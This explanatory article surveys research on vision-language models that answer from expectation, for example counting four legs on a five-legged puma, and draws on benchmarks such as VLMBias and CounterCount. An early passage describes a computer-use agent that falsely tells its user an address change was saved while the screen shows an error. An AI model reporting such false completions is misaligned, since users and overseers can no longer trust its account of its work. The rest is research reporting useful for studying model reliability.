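# Vision-language models that answer from expectation instead of the image or screen

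## How a model reads a picture or a screen, and how a prior answer is detected

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, read charts and X-rays, and operate software through screenshots. Sometimes a VLM's answer describes what is typical of the thing pictured instead of what the image shows. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add a fifth leg to an image of a puma, then asked five leading models of 2025 how many legs the animal had, and all five answered four.

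A similar error can happen on a screen with a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by repeatedly observing the interface and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Suppose an agent is asked to change the delivery address in an online shop. It types the new address and clicks Save, but the page comes back with a red line under the postcode field because the postcode is missing. The agent then tells its user that the address is up to date. The interface state, meaning what is true of the software at a given moment, is that the shop still holds the old address. This is a false completion, a run that ends as finished although a required change is missing.

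It isn't obvious that the two errors have the same cause. Both pass through the same machinery, though.

### From pixels to words

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, describes most current VLMs as having three parts that work in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, each list representing a small region. A projector converts these lists into image tokens, which are in the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens along with the question's text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the question and what the model has already written.

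*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the patch and token counts for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to form a 16 by 16 grid. The language model therefore receives 256 image tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. A puma's leg fills several of those squares, but a warning icon in a shrunken screenshot may take up only a small part of one.

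Inside the language model, image and text meet through attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Every token yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions:

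attention output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key vector, and softmax makes the weights add up to one. The model repeats the operation in many layers. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on reducing invented detail in model output, notes that attention works jointly over the image tokens and the text already written. More weight on the text therefore leaves less for the image, and the formula reserves no minimum share for the image.

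The order of the tokens also matters. In LLaVA-More, the open model that *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines, the image tokens come before the question, and a mask stops every token from drawing on later ones. The language model therefore processes the picture without information about the question, and later tokens have to extract the number of legs from the image tokens.

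Vision-language models may not need the image to answer a question. The language model has usually learned from an enormous amount of text before it sees any images. The image-text data used for later training is several orders of magnitude smaller, according to *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025). If the question is how many legs a puma has, the model can predict "four" from what it learned from text, with or without a picture.

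### What an agent adds

A computer-use agent runs this pipeline in a loop. The surrounding software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model along with the task and a written history of the run so far. The model writes a short text naming an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The software carries out the action, adds it to the history and takes another screenshot. The loop continues until the model issues the command that ends the run, usually with a message to the user.

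After the model clicks Save, its input contains two kinds of evidence about the address. The history records the click and often the model's remark that the click will store the form. The new screenshot shows the red line. Many agents discard old screenshots to save space but keep the text, so over a long run the record of what the agent meant to do grows faster than the record of what happened.

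The loop also adds a source of error that doesn't arise with a single photograph. If the software takes its screenshot before the page has finished loading, the model works from an outdated observation, meaning a screenshot or page description that no longer matches the live interface when the agent uses it. The model could read that image perfectly and still report the current state of the page incorrectly.

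### Telling looking from recalling

The prior answer is the one that is usually true of the kind of thing shown, regardless of what this image shows, such as "four" for a puma or "saved" after a click on Save. The grounded answer is the one that the image or screen itself supports. The two are the same in most pictures, so ordinary test images can't distinguish them. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of camels, which usually have humps, and basketballs, which are usually orange. A program with no image input could get full marks on a set of normal pumas by printing "four" every time. The five models in the puma test got full marks on unaltered pictures, which established that they had learned what is usually true of the subjects, but not whether they had used the images to answer.

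A counterfactual image is an image altered so that the prior answer and the grounded answer differ. The term "prior answer" comes from Luo and colleagues, who define the requirements for a good test item using probabilities. Let P(a | Q) be the probability of answer a given only the question, and P(a | Q, I) its probability given the question and the image. The prior answer should have a high P(a | Q) and a low P(a | Q, I), while the grounded answer should have a low P(a | Q) and a high P(a | Q, I). One of their items pairs an image of a ring-shaped football with a question about the ball's shape. To check the design, they gave their 300 questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o without images. It gave the prior answer to 92.33% of them and never gave the correct answer for either of a question's two altered images.

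A wrong answer to a counterfactual image is not always the prior answer. A model shown the five-legged puma might miscount and answer "six", or reply that the legs are hard to make out. Sun and colleagues therefore sort every scored response as correct, biased (it gives the prior answer) or other. The prior-following rate is the share of all responses to counterfactual images that give the prior answer; papers also call it "bias rate" or "prior-following error rate". For the five models that Vo and colleagues tested, the average over all their altered subjects was 17.05% correct, 75.70% prior and 7.25% other. About nine in ten errors were therefore the prior answer, which the researchers had written down in advance.

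Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered correctly on 78.3% of original images and 46.7% of altered ones. On the altered images, 51.3% of its answers were prior answers and only 2.0% were other answers. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Vo and colleagues, who worded their questions neutrally, because Sun and colleagues' main prompts mention the usual fact before asking about the picture, as a deliberate stress test.

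Sorting answers this way cannot always separate reliance on expectation from poor perception. On a yes-or-no question, the only clear wrong answer is normally the prior one, so both kinds of error get the same label. Similarly, a model that overlooks one of five legs answers four, which is also the prior answer. A high prior-following rate is good evidence of reliance on expectation, but ruling out poor counting takes further experiments.

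### When expectation is the right guide

Relying on what is usually true is often sensible. Bayes' rule gives the right amount of reliance, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of success after seeing the screen = odds before × (chance of this screen after a success ÷ chance of this screen after a failure)

In an invented example where saves succeed 95% of the time, the odds of success before anyone looks at the screen are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. The screen then shows an error message that is 100 times more likely after a failure than after a success. The odds of success become 19 to 100, so failure is now favoured by about 5 to 1, even though most saves succeed.

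Weaker evidence should not overturn the expectation that the save worked. If the screen shows only a slight flicker that is five times as likely after a failure as after a success, the odds are still 19 to 5 for success, and an agent that assumes the save worked is more likely to be right. With this track record of 19 successes per failure, failure becomes the more likely outcome only when what the screen shows is more than 19 times as likely after a failure as after a success.

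The same reasoning applies to the puma. Five-legged pumas are so rare that a careful viewer would discount a vague extra shape under the animal, since it is probably a tail or a shadow. But Vo and colleagues checked their animal pictures by hand and kept only those where the changed number of legs was clearly visible. It is reasonable for a model to start by expecting four legs, but it makes an error if it doesn't revise that expectation when the picture clearly shows five.

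### The tests before 2025

The problem predates today's models. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) complained that systems for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images, overwhelmingly replied "2" to questions beginning "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. Such answers raised scores on the standard datasets because the training and test questions had the same mix of answers. On one of these datasets, a system that received only the question scored 48.23%, compared with 54.40% for the matching system that also received the image.

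Agrawal and colleagues reshuffled the data into a new version, VQA-CP, so that the common answers changed between training and test. For "what sport" questions, the most frequent answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Accuracy fell to 23.51% for the system with the image, and from 60.97% to 34.39% for the best system they tried. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that newer models built on the Transformer, the design behind current language models, also dropped by at least 22%.

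Reshuffling exposes habits learned from one dataset, but it does little to detect answers drawn from general knowledge, such as where Delaware lies. Researchers began to alter the images to detect those. In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and asked the same yes-or-no questions about the originals and the edits. One edit swapped Delaware and Arizona on a map of the United States, and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best vision model, still answered from the real map. GPT-4V got every version of a question right only 31.42% of the time, against 15.60% for random answers.

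Guan and colleagues also sorted the failures. They counted a failure as "language hallucination" if the model was right about the original image and gave the same answer after the edit, and as "visual illusion" if the model seemed to have misread the image. Of GPT-4V's failures, 21.86% were language hallucination and 46.17% were visual illusion, with the rest mixed or uncertain. Misreading was the more common diagnosis on this mix of charts, geometry and optical illusions, which is some evidence against the idea that expectation explains most visual errors.

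*VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tries to rule out other explanations for a wrong answer before testing for priors. In its example, a picture shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A model must first answer correctly that the real statue holds a torch, recognise the statue in the altered picture, and answer in line with a written description that mentions the sword. Its answer from the picture alone counts only if it passes these checks. GPT-4o passed this last test 89.8% of the time. Two weaker models had nearly the same raw accuracy on it, 20.9% and 21.0%, but they scored 42.0% and 14.6% on the items where each had passed the earlier checks, so their similar raw accuracy reflected different faults. The recognition check is rather easy, however, because in the example it tests only whether the model has found the statue, not whether it has detected the sword.

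ViLP, a benchmark that Luo and colleagues released in early January 2025, strengthens the conflict between image and expectation by stating a familiar fact before each question. People answered 98.33% of the altered items correctly, and GPT-4o answered 66.17%. When the misleading sentence was removed, GPT-4o's score fell to 56.00%, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5-13B's rose from 35.33% to 41.5%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the sentence helped GPT-4o identify what the question was about. Mentioning the usual fact in a prompt therefore may not always raise the prior-following rate.

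### Answers with no picture at all

The extreme case is a question about an image that was never attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 such questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate number and a crowd of ninety-eight people. When the prompt also told the models to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them.

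The same researchers ran four models on six standard image and video benchmarks with the visual input removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. That figure includes lucky guesses. On the yes-or-no radiology questions in one of the benchmarks, random guessing alone would keep at least half of any model's score. But guessing can't explain all of the remaining accuracy, because the wording of the questions evidently reveals a lot about the answers. A small text-only model, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark without the X-rays, beat both the leading VLMs and the radiologists on held-out questions.

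When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They infer that a model behaves differently when it proceeds as if an image were there, but say they have not identified the mechanism. They also say their results do not show that models never use images.

To clean the benchmarks, they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, about three quarters of the total. With the images restored, GPT-5.1's score on a five-option microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected by chance. This is probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong option, which makes the cleaned test somewhat like a set of counterfactual images.

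An invented description is easy to spot when there is no image. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that when there is one, the output alone can't show whether the model used it. The study compares a model's answers with and without the image, and treats the resulting label as a behavioural proxy. The comparison is uninformative for a normal puma, because "four" is the right answer either way. If the puma has five legs, an unchanged "four" means the extra leg didn't affect the answer.

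## Logos, animals and boards with one element changed

The five-legged puma comes from VLMBias, a benchmark of 1,392 images. Vo and colleagues built it to measure how often models answer from general knowledge when the question doesn't prompt them to. Earlier tests mostly used yes-or-no questions that named the thing in dispute, such as whether the mouse is smaller than the cat, so a wrong answer might have come from the wording. VLMBias mainly uses neutrally worded counting questions.

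### The pictures and the questions

The benchmark covers seven areas. Five show familiar things with one countable element changed: animals with an extra leg, brand logos on cars and shoes, national flags, chess pieces at the start of a game, and game boards. An Adidas shoe has four stripes, an American flag fourteen, and a Sudoku grid ten rows. The sixth area covers classic optical illusions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. In the altered version the two circles actually differ in size, which reverses the correct answer.

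For the seventh area, the researchers invented grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. No model could have learned these grids from the internet, so a model's expectation about that cell comes from the neighbouring cells instead of general knowledge. This area therefore tests something slightly different from the other six.

The researchers used code to draw the flags, chess positions, boards, illusions and grids. For the animals, OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known species and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash produced a side view of each. Gemini then tried four times to add a leg to each view, and the researchers kept the best image for each of the 91 species with at least one good result. The logos took more manual work, partly because the image generators had the same bias toward familiar designs as the models under test. When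 asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini often drew the usual four. The researchers had GPT-4o draw the altered car logos separately and placed them on the cars by hand.

The researchers also deliberately made the logo task harder. In early trials, o4-mini could count four stripes on an altered Adidas logo against a plain white background, so they moved the logos onto cars and athletes' shoes. The logo scores therefore measure performance on logos in their usual surroundings, and models can do better on the same logo in isolation.

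The 1,392 images consist of 464 distinct pictures, each at three sizes. Vo and colleagues worded the counting question two ways for each image, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.

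### Scores by area

The models' perfect scores on unaltered pictures come from 132 questions about 66 images. For the illusions, these questions covered only the illusion's name, the question people usually ask about it and the standard answer, so they did not test whether the models could judge the lines and circles in the image.

The scores on the main test, averaged over the five models, were as follows.

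| Area | Images | Correct | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the seven areas | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The 17.05% average includes the illusion questions, which are yes-or-no, so guessing would get 50% of them right. The other six areas average 11.4% correct answers and 80.1% prior answers. Without the grids as well, the five areas that depend on general knowledge average 9.2% correct and 87.5% prior answers. These last two figures best summarize how often the models gave the usual answer about familiar things.

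The illusion score also mixes two kinds of image, since half of the 396 are unaltered. The models answered correctly on 78.02% of the unaltered illusions and 23.74% of the altered ones. The 49.05% in the table matches the share of wrong answers across both kinds, so it doesn't isolate how often the models followed their priors. On the altered illusions alone, they gave the textbook answer about 76% of the time. Sonnet 3.7 was an exception, doing better on the altered illusions (65.91% correct) than on the unaltered ones (42.68%).

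Within an area, the models did better when the altered element was large or stood apart from its neighbours. They counted 17.57% of shoe logos correctly but 0.44% of car logos, which take up much less of the picture. On flags, they scored 11.79% for stars and 4.52% for stripes, which touch each other. Reasoning models were clearly ahead only on chess pieces, where o3 and o4-mini scored above 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 26.74%, while the other two models scored below 10%.

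The errors also rarely changed between runs. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on the whole benchmark, the most common answer to each question made up 92.79% of the responses on average. Only 26.55% of questions got a correct answer in any of the five runs. The models' stated confidence averaged 91.25%.

### Names, surroundings and yes-or-no questions

If recognising the subject triggers the usual answer, making the subject easier to recognise should lower accuracy. The researchers added a strip with the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. The drop was largest for o4-mini and o3, at more than 6 percentage points each, and smallest for GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, at less than 3 each.

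Naming the subject in the question had a similar effect on the two models tested, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7. Their joint accuracy fell by 4.75 points, and their prior-following rate rose by 5.32 points. Most of the drop in accuracy came from chess pieces, where o4-mini's score fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. On animals, where both models already scored close to zero, the name made no difference.

In the opposite experiment, the researchers made the subject harder to recognise. They cut the logos out of their surroundings, cropped the animals to the lower half of the picture, and redrew or stripped down the code-generated images. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the prior-following rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. This was the largest gain from any change they made to the whole benchmark.

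However, only about half of the prior answers that disappeared became correct. Without the familiar setting, the share of other wrong answers rose from 7.25% to 26.74%, which points to a separate weakness in counting. Some of the gain may also come from simpler pictures, since an animal cropped to its legs leaves the model less to search through, and an optical illusion without its surrounding lines is hardly an illusion.

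The yes-or-no version used questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all of the original images but only 25.11% of the altered ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. In a related test, the question was whether the normal and altered animals, shown side by side, had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time.

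The correct answer was "no" for every altered image in both tests, so a bias toward "yes" could have helped push scores this far below chance. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left out yes-or-no questions because VLMs tend to answer "yes" regardless. Some of the logo questions are also debatable, since a shoe with four stripes might reasonably count as having an Adidas logo. The yes-or-no results agree with the counts but add little independent support.

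### Instructions, longer reasoning and tools

Telling the models to look more carefully barely helped. When Vo and colleagues preceded each question with an instruction to set aside prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, average accuracy rose by 1.87 points. A follow-up request to double-check the answer raised it to 2.70 points above the original score. On the animals, telling the models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and give the total raised accuracy from 2.12% to 2.80%.

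The researchers grouped answers from o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens used. As that number increased, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40% and then fell, while the prior-following rate tended to keep falling. On 36.1% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

Vo and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy at longer reasoning lengths to "overthinking". That is possible, but the models chose how long to reason, so difficult pictures may have led to both longer reasoning and more wrong answers. Accuracy would then fall with length even if the extra reasoning did no harm. The longest group also has only one answer from o3, 13 from o4-mini and 57 from Grok-4. Fixing the amount of reasoning in advance would distinguish between these explanations.

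The same problem affects the test of tools. Through the ChatGPT interface, o4-mini could run Python code to crop and enlarge an image. The researchers tested this on the largest image size only. Accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% for the same model on the same images without tools, a gain of 1.9 points. (The paper also gives a gain of 4.83 points, but that compares the largest images with all three sizes.)

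One reason for the small gain is that o4-mini used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions. When it did use them, it was right 51.59% of the time. But it may have used them mainly where they were likely to help, so this doesn't show that using tools on every question would bring the score to 50%. On animals, it used tools on 39.56% of the questions and still got only 8.33% of those right.

### Model size and training to count

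Larger models contain more knowledge about the world, which could help them recognize what an image shows or make them more likely to answer from expectation. Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large version of each of two open model families, measuring size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Model | Parameters | Correct | Prior answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
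| Pixtral-12B | 12 billion | 12.15% | 58.96% | 28.89% |
| Pixtral-Large | 124 billion | 13.60% | 72.31% | 14.09% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 billion | 16.62% | 52.56% | 30.82% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72 billion | 13.87% | 67.94% | 18.19% |

In both families, the larger model gave the prior answer about 15 points more often. Its accuracy hardly changed in one family and fell slightly in the other. The larger models gave fewer other wrong answers and more often answered with the usual number instead. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about size, but in these families, scale alone did not fix the problem.

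Training made more difference. Moondream-2B, Molmo-7B and Molmo-72B were trained to point, that is, to output coordinates for each object they count. They averaged 36.02% correct, about twice the score of the five commercial models, and gave prior answers 34.50% of the time. Moondream-2B, with only two billion parameters, counted the animals' legs correctly 74.36% of the time. For the counting tasks, the researchers used an interface that returns only a list of coordinates and took the length of the list as the answer, so a model couldn't skip the search for legs and write "four".

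Pointing is optional for the two Molmo models. They pointed for 38.87% of the questions that began with "How many" and 63.18% of those that began with "Count". Their accuracy rose from 29.49% with "How many" to 45.29% with "Count", while the commercial models gained only 1.20 points from the same change. When the Molmo models pointed at the animals, they were right 82.78% and 90.11% of the time. But Moondream-2B, which also points, scored 0% on the patterned grids, and none of the three models reached 20% on the logos.

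### Ambiguous pictures and large counts

Alzahrani and colleagues object that earlier datasets on counting bias, including VLMBias, are small, often require large counts, or contain ambiguous images. If so, a wrong answer might reflect a hard or unclear picture rather than bias. To avoid this, they built a new set of pictures with mostly small counts.

Large counts can't explain the overall pattern, although several areas do involve them. A chessboard with one piece missing holds 31 pieces, and a Go board normally has 19 lines each way. The models scored lowest of all, 2.12%, on the animals, which have three or five legs, and their highest score among the counting tasks was on chess pieces. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues tested separately, showed an even sharper contrast, scoring 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals.

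The results for game boards are harder to interpret. The five models scored 0% on both Go and Sudoku, and 93.45% of their answers across all the boards were the number found on a standard board. A model that tried to count 20 lines and lost track would probably give various wrong numbers, so miscounting doesn't explain this pattern well. But a model could also be unable to count such dense lines and fall back on 19, the standard number for Go. The answers alone don't show whether a model did this or never tried to count.

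The best control for ambiguity is a test with people, which covers only the animals. The 78 participants saw each picture for a fixed time between 0.2 and 2 seconds, then chose an answer from a list.

| Viewing time | Correct, altered animals | Prior answer, altered animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |

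The paper's conclusion gives the human range as about 45% to 96%, but the detailed results for altered animals run from 50% to 93.75%. People chose from a list, which is easier than producing a number, so the comparison slightly favours them, but the gap between 93.75% and 2.12% is far too large for that to explain. The extra legs are plainly visible. People who had only a fifth of a second to look gave the usual number about a third of the time, so people also rely on expectation when their view is that brief.

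Nobody ran the same test on the other six areas, and the car logos are the most doubtful case. The emblem is small, the commercial models were almost always wrong, and the pointing models also struggled with logos. Average accuracy rose only from 15.43% to 18.28% when the researchers increased the longer side of the images from 384 to 1,152 pixels. But enlarging a photograph does not necessarily add detail, and the emblem still fills the same small fraction of it.

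The results show no clear sign that a model does unusually well or badly on pictures from its own family's image generator. On the animal pictures, which came from Gemini, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 3.7 gave the prior answer every time, and o4-mini did so 97.25% of the time.

The objection therefore weakens the evidence that expectation is the cause much more for the boards and car logos than for the animals. The animal evidence is stronger because the counts are small, the researchers checked the pictures by hand, people can read them in two seconds, and a tiny model that has to point gets most of them right.

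### Leg counts inside the vision encoder

When the models fail on pictures that people find easy, the number of legs might be lost in the vision encoder or somewhere after it. Vo and colleagues investigated this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a model's internal numbers. They used LLaVA-OneVision-S, an open model with a small, half-billion-parameter language model, and generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs.

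The probe works as follows. For each picture, the researchers averaged the encoder's output over all regions into a single list x of 1,152 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a fifth leg as

P(five legs) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of 1,152 weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure set both using 5,598 labelled pictures, while the encoder stayed fixed. On 696 new pictures, the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time on the same task, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

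When the researchers repeated the probe at later stages, its accuracy was 91.24% after the projector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and that the language model overrides this evidence with memorised knowledge. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention in the final layer fell on all five rings of an altered Audi logo while the model answered "4".

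A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it or could use it without further training. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples of exactly this distinction, and it only had to choose between four and five, which is easier than counting.

The procedure for making the animals puts five-legged pictures through an extra editing step that four-legged ones do not need. If the edits left faint traces, the probe could have detected those as well as the extra leg. A fair comparison would also edit the four-legged pictures without changing the number of legs.

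As a control, the researchers drew abstract images of four or five rectangles, for which there is no usual number. The probe at the last layer reached 100%, but the complete model reached only 65.52%. The gap between what a probe can read and what this model answers is therefore large even when expectation has no obvious role. The gap is bigger for animals, which fits the idea that expectation makes matters worse, but part of it seems to come from a general difficulty in turning visual information into a number. All these results come from one small model and may not carry over to the five commercial ones.

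### Scores of later models

The five models in the main test date from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues also tested two newer ones, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Grok-4 scored 17.71%, no better than the older models. GPT-5 reached 30.72%, mostly because of its results on chess pieces, and still gave the prior answer 57.36% of the time.

More recent scores come from *Seed2.0*, by ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of TikTok's Chinese owner. An early results table lists the test as "VLMsAreBiased", and an updated table lists it as "VLMBias". Two models have identical scores in both tables, so the names clearly refer to the same test.

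| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.25 | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 30.72 | Vo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | ByteDance Seed |
| GPT-5.2 High | 28 | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Pro High | 50.6 | ByteDance Seed |
| GPT-5.4 High | 42.8 | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 | ByteDance Seed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro High | 73.5 | ByteDance Seed |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | ByteDance Seed |
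| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026) | 80.6 | ByteDance Seed |

These scores are almost certainly accuracies, like the paper's. VLMBias also yields a prior-following rate, where lower is better, but the early ByteDance table marks such tests with a downward arrow, and this row has none. The result for GPT-5.2 High, 28, is also close to the 30.72 that Vo and colleagues measured for GPT-5.

The method of averaging is less certain. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) describes special scoring rules for several other tests but none for this one, and it does not specify whether the score includes the yes-or-no identification questions. The averaging method can change a result by several points. The 2025 average would be about 22% instead of 17.05% if it gave equal weight to every image instead of every area, because the illusions make up more than a quarter of the images.

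A difference of that size can't account for the improvement. If ByteDance averaged the seven areas equally, Seed2.0 Lite would need about 77% on the other six areas to reach 80.6 even if it got every illusion right, compared with 11.4% for the 2025 models. The best spring 2026 models evidently count most of the altered elements correctly. The images have been public since 2025, so some of the gain could come from training on them or on similar pictures.

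Progress has also been uneven. In the updated table, GPT-5.4 High and Gemini 3.1 Pro High are within two points of each other on MathVision, a test of mathematics with pictures, and on BabyVision, another test of perception, but they are more than 30 points apart on VLMBias. General skill with images evidently doesn't determine how a model handles a picture of a five-legged animal, and the results from the counting models had already suggested this.

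In the ByteDance tables, whose newest entry is from April 2026, more than half of GPT-5.4 High's answers and about a fifth of Seed2.0 Lite's are wrong. The tables don't include scores by area or prior-following rates, so it is unclear whether most of these errors still give the usual number or are now ordinary miscounts.

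## Separating prior answers from poor counting

A model that gives the usual number may have recalled it without counting, or it may have failed to count correctly. It is neglecting available evidence only if it could have counted and didn't.

### Small counts on familiar subjects

CounterCount, the dataset of mostly small counts from Alzahrani and colleagues, has 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects. One image in each pair is normal, and the other changes the number of one part, for example by giving a giraffe five heads, a car six wheels or Hello Kitty one eye. The researchers made the images with Google's image generator Nano-Banana and checked every pair by hand.

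In the main test, a model chooses among four numbers: the correct one, the usual one and two distractors. The 16 models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and 14 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

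People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes, and each person had up to 25 seconds per image. If each person were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The participants had also passed a trial of ten pictures, six of them altered, so they knew to expect unusual numbers. The human scores show that the pictures are readable, but they probably overstate how well one unprepared person would do.

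The 42-point drop alone doesn't show that the models can count, because they could answer correctly about the normal pictures from memory. The specific wrong answers they gave are more informative.

### How the wrong answers are distributed

On the altered images, 39.1% of responses gave the usual number and 11.4% gave another wrong number, so 77% of the errors were prior answers. Some of these would occur by chance, because the usual number is one of only three wrong options. If the errors had fallen evenly on those three, the responses would have looked like this:

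| Response to altered images | Observed | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Usual number | 39.1% | 16.8% |
| Another wrong number | 11.4% | 33.7% |

The usual number was more than twice as common as it would be if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. A rough model can also allow for lucky guesses by assuming that guesses fall evenly on all four options. Each distractor drew about 5.7% of responses, so guesses would also account for 5.7% of responses among both the correct answers and the usual-number answers. That leaves 43.8% of responses as real correct counts and 33.4% as answers drawn to the usual number, about two thirds of all errors instead of 77%.

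The pattern persisted when the models had to complete a sentence with their own number, so the option list doesn't explain it. Accuracy was 46.8% and the prior-following rate was 39.3%. About 74% of errors were therefore still the usual number, even though a miscount could now have produced any number.

Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if poor counting were the cause, the errors would be spread over different numbers. This is true of a model that counts badly and reports the result, but not of one that fails to reach a count and falls back on the usual number, which is a sensible guess when the picture is unclear. The distribution of errors is good evidence that most of the wrong answers come from expectation, but it can't establish that the models were able to count the parts.

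### Missing parts and extra parts

The prior-following rate was much higher when the edit removed parts (64–67%) than when it added them (22–36%).

This difference is hard to explain by missed legs. A model that misses one leg would answer "four" for a five-legged dog, but "two" for a three-legged dog. To answer "four" for a three-legged dog, a model has to add a leg that the picture doesn't show, and the models made this kind of error more often.

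Two features of the test may inflate the figure for removed parts. First, a leg that isn't visible could be hidden behind another, so "four" is a more reasonable answer for a three-legged animal than for a five-legged one. The researchers checked that the edited regions were fully visible, and the human score of 97.5% suggests that few pictures are misleading, though it covers added and removed parts together. Second, the rule for choosing distractors can make a miscount look like an answer from expectation. For Hello Kitty with one eye, the options are one, two, three and four, so a model that overcounts by one picks the usual number. Larger additions avoid this problem. The options for the five-headed giraffe are one, three, five and six, and a model that answers "one" is unlikely to have simply miscounted.

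Poor counting still contributes to the errors. Accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the correct number was two to 20% when it was seven or more, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. On normal images, where memory is enough, accuracy didn't fall as the number of parts increased.

Results vary just as much by subject. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered bugs and 9% of the altered buildings. The strength of the expectation probably explains some of this gap, since most children know that a spider doesn't have four legs, while a cottage could easily have three chimneys. But bugs also have many thin legs, which are harder to count than chimneys. The models had trouble even with normal currency symbols, getting only 66% right, and their accuracy fell by just 12 points after the edits.

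### Counting compared with colours and relations

If poor counting adds errors of its own, prior answers should make up a smaller share of the errors on counting questions than on questions about colour or behaviour. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison with 300 image pairs: 100 with an unusual number of parts, 100 with an unusual attribute, such as a blue banana, and 100 with an unusual relation, such as a mouse hunting a cat. Each multiple-choice question again has three wrong options, one of which is the usual answer. The averages over the eight models tested, which include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are as follows.

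| What the edit changed | Correct, normal images | Correct, altered images | Share of errors that are prior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 88.5% | 62.1% | 63.4% |
| Attribute | 93.9% | 65.1% | 87.6% |
| Relation | 95.5% | 73.6% | 75.8% |

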